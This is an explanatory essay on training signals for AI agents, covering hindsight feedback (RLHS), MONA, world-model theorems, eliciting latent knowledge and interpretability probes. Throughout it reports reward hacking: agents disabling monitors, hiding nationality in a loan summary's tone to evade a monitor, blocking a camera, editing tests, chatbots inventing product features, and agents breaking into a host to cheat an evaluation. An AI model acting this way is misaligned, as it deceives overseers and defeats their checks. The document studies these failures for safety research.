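Suppose raters compare two plans for the full disk, deleting the backup folder at once or searching for a second copy first. They share the company's values (1 for freeing the space, −100 for losing data), and r is the expected value they assign to each plan. Raters who know that an unchecked deletion has a 5% risk of data loss value it at −4 and the search at 0.851. By the formula, they choose the search 99% of the time. Raters who took the 0.1% figure from the logs value the unchecked deletion at 0.9 and choose it 51%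 of the time. Optimisation enlarges this mistake, because an agent that maximises r will choose the unchecked deletion every time for its slightly higher reward, unless the penalty prevents this.

### Scoring what happens

Outcome training rewards an action for its effects. The quantity to maximise is the expected value from the previous section:

Σ P(outcome | do(action)) × V(outcome)

Reinforcement learning can estimate an action's expected reward without anyone's forecast, by letting the agent act many times and averaging the rewards. If an agent in a sandbox deletes folders without checking them and loses data in 5% of trials, its average reward will settle near −4, whatever the administrators or raters believed.

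This works only if someone measures the losses. Suppose the company notices a share q of them, because most lost files aren't missed until the trial is over. An unchecked deletion then appears to be worth 1 − 5q, and searching first appears to be worth 0.951 − 0.1q. These are equal when q is 1%, so the agent will learn to search first if more than 1% of losses are noticed, and will learn to skip the search if fewer are. The threshold is low because each loss does so much harm, but a reward for free disk space alone still falls below it because it counts no losses.

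| Training signal | What the disk agent learns | Data losses per 10,000 folders |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with no record of the search | Delete 95.1% of folders at random | 476 |
| Preference, from raters who expect a 0.1% risk | Delete every folder | 500 |
| Preference, from raters who expect a 5% risk | Search first | 10 |
| Outcome, with fewer than 1% of losses measured | Delete every folder | 500 |
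| Outcome, with more than 1% of losses measured | Search first | 10 |

### Feedback before and after the outcome

A person who rates advice immediately hasn't yet seen its effects, so the rating is a forecast of them. In the disk example, the raters based their forecast on old logs. In practice, the forecast often comes from the AI system itself, which can then get a better rating by making the rater more optimistic. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) notes that current methods still rely heavily on real-time judgments of individual responses.

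Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this problem and propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A simulated user acts on the AI's advice, a world model simulates the result, and only then does an evaluator give feedback. They define two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, EU(s) is the user's expected utility from that state onwards, b is what the user believes after the conversation, and w is what the world model predicts. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing b, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. It cannot change w this way if the world model predicts the state of the world without seeing the conversation. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that hindsight helps even when the world model is inaccurate, since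 the chatbot has no incentive to distort it.

They also prove a result about how much hindsight is enough. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and chooses between two histories according to a logistic rule like Bradley-Terry. If the histories' true total rewards are R₁ and R₂, the probability of preferring the first lies within the range

σ(β[R₁ − R₂ ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)])

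where σ is the logistic function, β is how sharply the evaluator responds to differences, γ is the discount on each later step, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the uncertain term is 9 for N = 0, the case of immediate feedback, and about 0.05 for N = 50. The error shrinks exponentially as the evaluator sees further ahead.

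The theorem limits only the error from consequences that arrive after the evaluator stops watching, not errors in the simulation or effects that the evaluator overlooks. The argument about incentives also has a gap, because a chatbot that cannot change the world model's errors might still learn to recommend whatever the model overrates, just as planners in the previous section drifted towards plans that their models overestimated.

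The experiments used chatbots that advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees a table of eight features for each product, some marked as unspecified, and the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the results and gave the feedback. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

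Training on immediate feedback made the chatbots popular with customers but harmful to them. On a scale from −1 to 1, customers of a Llama-2 chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from a reward model gave it an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, while their true utility averaged −0.71. Fitting the chatbot directly to a fixed set of comparisons instead gave a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51. The chatbots invented features that customers had asked about and didn't mention drawbacks.

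The researchers then tried two kinds of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns a limited amount about the result, such as whether the product met the requirement. This lowered the first chatbot's satisfaction rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model, rather than the larger one, simulated the results, utility was still 0.12. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer learns everything about all the options, and satisfaction and utility rose together during training.

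Feedback based on partial hindsight can miss a cheaper alternative. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two of the machines had, one for $950 and the other for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so nothing in the customer's later experience would have revealed the cheaper option, and the training gave the chatbot no incentive to mention it. The customer's utility was the lower price divided by the price paid, 770/950, or 0.81.

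Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and prepared answers from each chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
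|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers' satisfaction ratings at the end of the conversation barely differed between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers did. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On one set of tests for invented facts, it raised average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

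The purchases were imaginary, and each product either met the requirement or didn't, whereas real advice is harder to judge. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people who used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots, then to rate them again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. Of 182 conversations, 71 had a follow-up. People lowered their trust more often than they raised it, often after checking the chatbot's answers against other sources. The sample is tiny, and the later event might have had nothing to do with the advice, but the downward shift matches the shopping study.

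### The case for leaving outcomes out

A line of work that began with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recommends against training very capable agents on outcomes, even if evaluators give better feedback after seeing the outcome. In 2014 Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

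An agent that maximises outcomes gains from any mistake in the definition of a good outcome, or in the instrument that measures it. If it knows more than its overseers, it may find mistakes that they couldn't. An approval-directed agent gains nothing by steering towards a result that the overseer didn't foresee, because it doesn't choose actions by their results. Christiano also expected its failures to be milder. If an overseer gives careless ratings, the agent will probably do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work hard to keep people from correcting it. The overseer also has to judge only one action at a time, which is much easier than judging whole futures.

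The overseer's ratings can be wrong too, and an agent that searches widely for highly rated actions will find some that the overseer misjudges. Christiano suggested applying the same rule to the agent's internal steps, so that it would never search for a misjudged action unless the overseer approved of the search. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work, addresses the related objection that approval rewards an agent for merely seeming to do what its operators want. It proposes training the agent to explain its actions in any amount of detail, thoroughly inspecting a random sample of the explanations, and punishing the agent severely if they seem subversive. This works only if the explanations match what the agent has worked out internally, which training does not guarantee. Some researchers also worry that imitation and approval training could give a system hidden goals.

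The ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, the agent will cross, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. The disk agent would delete the folder for the same reason. Deletion is right for 95% of folders, so its expected rating is 0.95, although its expected value is −4. To prevent this, the overseer has to give a very low rating to a deletion that destroys data, or approve of searching first.

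Approval-directed agents also lose some performance. They take an action only if it looks good to both themselves and their overseer, so their decisions are limited by whichever of the two is weaker. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer considers good.

### Approval without feedback from outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximises the present reward plus the expected sum of later ones:

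r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the approval. The overseer may consult other people, commission research or open a prediction market, but the approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. All of the agent's long-range planning must therefore come from the overseer's predictions about which plans will turn out well.

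The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. Suppose the disk agent loses reward when a monitoring program reports missing files. Ordinary training could teach it to disable the program and then delete folders. Under MONA, the reward from the later deletions doesn't reinforce disabling the program, so the agent would learn to disable it only if the overseer approved of that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but none to influence later states and rewards. It can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

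They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for passing code. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA it scored lower on the reward it was training on, but higher on a separate set of good tests.
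- **Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It gave a Welsh applicant's finances a favourable summary, and the same finances a doubtful one when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The monitor noticed nothing. With MONA, the model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
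- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push in both. MONA's agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These environments are small, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would be rewarded. The first two have only two steps each. For the coding task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at the problems for training to show much improvement. The comparison is still informative, because the two methods differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

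Another loan experiment tested whether approval could safely depend on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish each case, and used the quality of its decision as approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back, as the new model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model's decisions. A source of approval that looks independent can bring the problem back if the agent's output can influence it.

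How much performance MONA gives up depends on how well the overseer can foresee consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, which gives every action its true long-run value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. But an overseer who could provide that would already have solved the prediction problem. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, which imitation does not guarantee. It probably wouldn't discover anything like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, because people can mostly detect and correct those systems' reward hacks.

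*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with a learned model as the overseer instead of a perfect one. In the published results for neural-network agents in the camera environment, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of episodes. MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating, and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. The best run with learned approval also led to no cheating, but to the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. Those agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiments, so the low figure may mainly reflect too little training. They also had little chance to cheat, because they seldom did anything successfully.

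### What each signal misses

*RLHS* and *MONA* address different failures, although their advice seems opposite, since *RLHS* adds outcomes to the feedback and *MONA* keeps them out. The shopping chatbot exploited its evaluator within a single conversation by making a false claim that the evaluator could not check. MONA does not prevent this, because the claim earns approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say the same of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They describe hindsight simulation as a remedy for such single-step problems, but argue that very capable systems would be safer if feedback relied on foresight alone and other methods helped overseers judge each step.

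The experiments also differ in how complete their outcome measures were. In the shopping task, where outcomes were a better guide than approval, the measure of utility covered everything the customer was supposed to care about, so more information about outcomes could only help. Approval was the better guide in the loan task, where the measure counted correct decisions and ignored how the model reached them. The company in that scenario did not want nationality to influence decisions, but the measure rewarded the model for using it.

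Approval can be no better than the overseer's forecast. An overseer who believes that deletions lose data 0.1% of the time will approve of deleting the folder without checking it, and neither Christiano's proposal nor MONA will prevent this. Outcome training in a sandbox would quickly reveal the true 5% risk. But if the agent can disable the program that reports missing files, outcome training may teach it to do so, and even an overseer who forecasts poorly might object to that.

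Developers could try to combine the two by giving the overseer better forecasts while keeping results out of the training signal. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of doing this from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the next, they predict how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Delegating the forecast to a more powerful predictor allows more ambitious plans, but an accurate forecast could lead the overseer to approve of a trick. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score. An overseer therefore needs to know why a plan is likely to score well, as well as how likely it is. Simulating outcomes is riskier still, and using real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

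### Passing tests is a narrow kind of outcome

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained coding and research agents on outcomes that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method, *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The reward for an answer y is verify(y, y*), the result of a program that checks y against a known standard y*. For code, the program usually runs a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them because they are inexpensive, consistent and unaffected by flattery. It adds that they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal".

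The proxy often differs from the goal. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often coding agents took shortcuts before its developers added defences. Agents read the project's version history, where the solution may already be stored, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that used the features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower. For every tenfold increase in the size of the program, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points among the worst tenth of runs. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems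 too broad, because weaker models had larger gaps and some of their failures may be ordinary mistakes.

An agent that passes a check without cheating may still have caused unwanted effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the checking programs for two collections of office and app tasks that researchers also use for training. In one task, an agent must request money from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich took a correct solution and repeated its last request, so that one colleague received two. The checker passed it, and three published training methods would have given it full reward. In the other collection, a checker that ran once after submission passed all 36 forms in which Abrich had filled in an unrequested field. Forms with deliberate omissions or wrong values never passed. Abrich relates this to McCarthy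 and Hayes's frame problem, because the checkers confirm that the requested change happened but do not reliably confirm that everything else stayed the same.

*EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task similar to the disk example, in which an agent must archive certain files before deleting them and leave everything else alone. The first version of the checker accepted runs that also created an unwanted extra archive. A revised version compared the complete final filesystem with the expected one and allowed only authorised archive and delete operations. This closes the loophole within the task, but in a real company the same deletion might also break a nightly job on another machine or destroy records that a colleague needs next year. Comparing one filesystem would detect neither.

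## What a trained agent already predicts, and how to get it reported

An agent may foresee effects that no checking program looks for. A disk agent that has worked on a company's machines for months might predict that deleting a backup folder will break a nightly job, even if nothing in its training rewarded it for mentioning this. Overseers would not have to work out the effect themselves if the agent knew about it and they could get it to report what it knew.

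### Competent agents must contain a world model

Many successful agents are *model-free*, meaning that training adjusts their policy directly without building an explicit world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise this way, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model-free agent must have learned a world model if it can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals.

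The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other state. Given a goal and a history, the agent's policy always picks the same action.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives, and the *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to work.

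The agent doesn't have to be perfect. *Regret* is the usual name for how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, and Richens and colleagues measure it with a maximum failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so it covers agents of any design or training.

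The theorem states that for n greater than 1, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus 1/n. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as n grows, so an agent that often fails must still have learned a lot if its goals are long enough.

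### Recovering a probability by hand

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching its first action. Suppose the disk agent works in a sandbox that refills the disk after each attempt, and that compressing the log files frees enough space 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the agent two ways to succeed:

- take action A, then compress the logs on ten occasions when the disk is full, freeing enough space *at most* k times;
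- take action B, then do the same, freeing enough space *more than* k times.

Actions A and B only signal which bet the agent has chosen. Since the agent can't influence how often compression works, it should pick the likelier bet. The observer starts with k = 0 and raises it one step at a time:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First action of an agent with no regret |
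|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |

The agent switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 30%. The exact match is partly luck, because with ten attempts the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 14.5 percentage points. Ten attempts need a goal depth of 21 (one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt).

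An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose any bet that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might switch as early as k = 2 or as late as k = 4, which would give estimates of 20% or 40%.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. The agents' average regret therefore seems to matter more in practice than their worst failures, at least in an environment this small.

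The result is weakest for the outcomes that matter most to safety. Suppose an observer uses the same ten-attempt bets to recover the 5% risk of losing data in an unchecked deletion. There is a 60% chance of no loss in ten deletions, so the agent bets on "at most k" even at k = 0, and the observer records a risk of zero. The agent's choice would reveal the risk only if the bet covered at least 14 deletions, or 693 for a risk of 0.1%. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with some regret or a limited goal depth need not have learned about rare transitions. Losing the only copy of a file is also irreversible, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Observers could ask about such a loss only in a sandbox they can reset.

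### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem isn't useful for goals of depth 1, where the agent pursues only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If it prefers compressing logs to clearing a cache, the chances of success might be 30% and 20%, or 90% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that nobody can put any limit on a transition probability by watching even a perfect agent of this kind. Longer goals are informative because they make the agent compare a probability with a numerical threshold, as in the bets above.

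A short-sighted agent may still have a world model. MONA, the training method that withholds rewards from later steps, does not by itself force an agent to learn one, but a language model may have learned a great deal about the world before MONA training.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions. One is that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the agent randomises, the observer looks at which first action is more probable. The error is larger but still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. δ must also be below 0.5, because an agent that chose its first action by tossing a fair coin could always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices would contain no information.

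Cifuentes also shows that the result holds when the agent can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all ten attempts. It only needs to know which bet is better at the start. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

A further improvement makes the questions much simpler. The original goals bundle together every possible order of successes and failures, while Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as one success against several failures in a row. For the compression example, the relevant probabilities are

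0.7³ = 0.343 > 0.3 > 0.7⁴ = 0.240

An agent with no regret therefore prefers three failures in a row to one success, and one success to four failures in a row. If p is the unknown probability of success, the first choice implies that (1 − p)³ ≥ p and the second that p ≥ (1 − p)⁴, so p lies between 27.6% and 31.8%. These two questions give a tighter estimate than the ten-attempt bets guarantee.

The extension assumes that goals refer to the true state of the world, even though the agent sees only observations, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent might not need to know the true transition probabilities. For example, an agent whose goal is for a monitor to report no missing files must be able to predict the monitor's reports, but it might not need to know about the files.

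### What the agent does with its knowledge

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy encodes a world model. They don't prove that the agent uses this model to plan or to prevent harm. An agent clearing disk space might accurately estimate the risk that deleting a folder poses to the company's data and delete it anyway, because its goal is to free space.

The theorem also recovers the environment's true behaviour, but an overseer may want to know what the agent believes, particularly if it is mistaken. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its errors. A disk agent that had taken the 0.1% figure from the administrators' logs would reveal its mistake, given enough attempts.

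The recovered model leaves out some causal relations. Suppose that after some action, a server goes down and an alarm goes off in the same step. The transition probabilities would be the same whether the alarm shut down the server or the shutdown set off the alarm, but someone who plans to disconnect the alarm needs to know which happened. Richens and Everitt found earlier that an agent must know such causal relations to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment. An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach new goals in an unchanged environment.

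Richens and colleagues' observer can learn a lot from an agent's behaviour because the observer can set any goal and knows in advance that the agent is good at all of them. Bellot and colleagues found that past behaviour often reveals almost nothing about an agent's choices in a new setting, but their observer only watches the agent pursue one goal. An agent that fails on purpose, or that chooses its first actions to mislead, violates Richens and colleagues' assumption that it is good at every goal.

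The result is still stronger than Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used to argue that a controller must share the structure of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby proved only that a certain kind of ideal controller has a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, so it need not model anything.

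Questioning the agent about one transition at a time is infeasible in large environments. The experimental environment had at most 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), but a computer described by 1,000 yes-or-no properties has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the observer would have to specify the relevant ones before asking about them. Researchers would also need to test separately whether the recovered predictions are consistent with each other. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. The alternative is to read predictions from inside the agent, but researchers would then need a way to tell whether the readings reflect what the agent actually predicts.

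### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this question using an imagined AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. People check on the diamond through a camera. Developers train a predictor to forecast what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system then searches for actions that lead to video in which the diamond looks safe.

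Suppose it finds two plans. Locking the door gives a 95% chance that the diamond stays, and the camera will show it if it does. The other plan lets a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and leave with the real one. The predictor's forecasts for the second plan might be

P(camera shows a diamond | do(photograph plan)) = 99%

P(diamond is in the vault | do(photograph plan)) = 0%

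The two forecasts are consistent and correct. But the system compares plans by the video, so it chooses the photograph (99% against 95%). To predict the video correctly, the predictor had to account for the photograph and the theft. Its information about the missing diamond is *latent knowledge*, which a model has inferred about the world but does not necessarily report.

The natural remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second model that takes the predictor's internal activity as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People watch videos, answer the question themselves, and train the reporter to give the same answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training might produce. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* infers from the same internal activity what a person watching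 the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happened | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, photograph over lens | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

The human simulator matches all three labels and the direct translator matches two, so training on all three favours the simulator. If the developers could remove every example in which the camera had fooled the labellers, the reporters would tie, and the developers still couldn't tell from the scores which one they had. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the labellers judge by the video. The reporters disagree only when that judgment is wrong, which is when the developers most need the truth. Customers' immediate ratings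 of the shopping chatbots had the same weakness.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat the problem as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other tries to describe a possible case in which that method would produce a human simulator. A proposal succeeds only if nobody can find such a case.

One proposal is to give the labellers better tools, such as AI assistants that could examine the video, point out a faint edge around the photograph, or suggest another sensor. The labellers would make fewer mistakes, and a reporter that imitated them would be more useful. The counterexample is tampering so sophisticated that even people with the best available help would miss it, such as a theft that uses physics they don't understand. A reporter that simulates assisted humans would fit all the new labels perfectly and still report that the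 diamond is safe. The proposal reduces the number of thefts that can fool the labellers, but doesn't remove the incentive to simulate them.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. Simulating a person seems like a lot of work, while a translator might only have to look up a fact the predictor already has. If so, a strong enough preference for simplicity would select the translator. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in terms very different from ours. It might track fields and particles, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". The translator would then need a long set of rules for converting one description into the other, and those rules could get longer as the predictor grows, while simulating a person would get no harder.

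To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose that simulating a labeller takes a million parameters and that a translator needs a thousandth as many parameters as the predictor. If the predictor has 100 million parameters, the translator needs only 100,000, so the penalty favours it over the simulator. If the predictor has 10 billion, the translator needs 10 million, and the penalty favours the simulator instead. The penalty would work in tests on small systems and then fail without warning on large ones.

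These worst cases show that a method can fail, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Large networks may also organise their knowledge in terms that people can recognise, which would make translation easy. LawZero, a nonprofit AI laboratory, offers a partial answer by changing how the predictor is trained to treat what people say. Most experiments instead start with an existing model and try to find out what it knows.

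### Detecting false measurements

Early experiments tested small versions of the diamond problem. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with a measurement so that it indicates a good outcome that did not occur, as the photograph does. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred. Detection methods were given a language model that could predict the measurements accurately. When every measurement was positive, they had to tell whether the outcome was real or the measurements had been tampered with. The researchers knew the right answers because they had designed the tampering themselves. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

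By 2026 developers had real cases of reward hacking to study. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they could cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built *probes* to detect it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works, and estimates whether some property is present. Probes use little enough compute to run while an agent is working.

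This is good evidence that models represent more about their own cheating than they disclose. But each probe detects only one thing, and researchers usually need labelled examples to train it. They have no labels for forms of cheating that nobody has recognised, so a probe will catch those only if they produce the same internal signal. A probe for reward hacking also wouldn't reveal an honest mistake. If the disk agent believes that another copy exists, there may be no sign of cheating to detect.

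### Translating activations into text

The simplest way to find out what an agent expects is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic expects its Claude models to do more of their thinking internally, without it appearing in text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

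Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to turn the internal part into readable text. Their system uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* takes a vector of activations h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

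‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activations from a description, the description must contain a good deal of information about them. As Anthropic explains in a summary of the work, researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so they measure how accurately the model rebuilds the activations instead.

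This formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and training from scratch produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained the two copies on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. After that, the reconstructor accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are connected to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related details such as carrots to cheese. They rebuilt activations from both versions and shifted the model's activations along the difference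 between them. With a large enough shift, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd. It is still better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the described plan changed what the model wrote.

The descriptions have also helped explain unexpected behaviour. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", and the descriptions had referred to Russian before the model reached that word. These findings led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions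 translated into English with answers left in other languages.

Some of the findings concern beliefs that the model never put into words. During safety tests before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested. The researchers had no independent record of what it believed, so they could check only whether the suspicion varied as expected. It did, appearing more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. An agent that recognises a test may predict different consequences for its actions there than in real use, so its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to how it acts elsewhere.

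In another experiment, the researchers knew the answer because they used a model that others had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They asked an AI agent to investigate the model and find the cause of the misalignment. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those that couldn't, and some succeeded without access to the data that had caused the problem. This gain came from a complete investigation, in which the agent could follow up a description and discard it if nothing supported it.

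### False details and how far to trust them

The descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this *confabulation* and find that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and check important findings by other means.

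That is a serious limitation for predicting consequences, because the specifics often decide whether an action is safe. A description of the disk agent's activations might correctly show that it was thinking about backup copies, but the overseer needs to know whether the agent expects a copy of this folder to exist. An invented detail could easily reverse the answer.

This method avoids one cause of the diamond problem. Training does not reward the verbaliser for agreeing with a human's answer, so it does not directly favour a human simulator. But it does not directly favour the truth either, because the two copies could use false statements as a code that the reconstructor learns to decode. In a small open model, an autoencoder that began with deliberately false descriptions learned to rebuild activations almost as well as a normal one, while more than 99% of its claims remained false. A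 good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular claim is correct.

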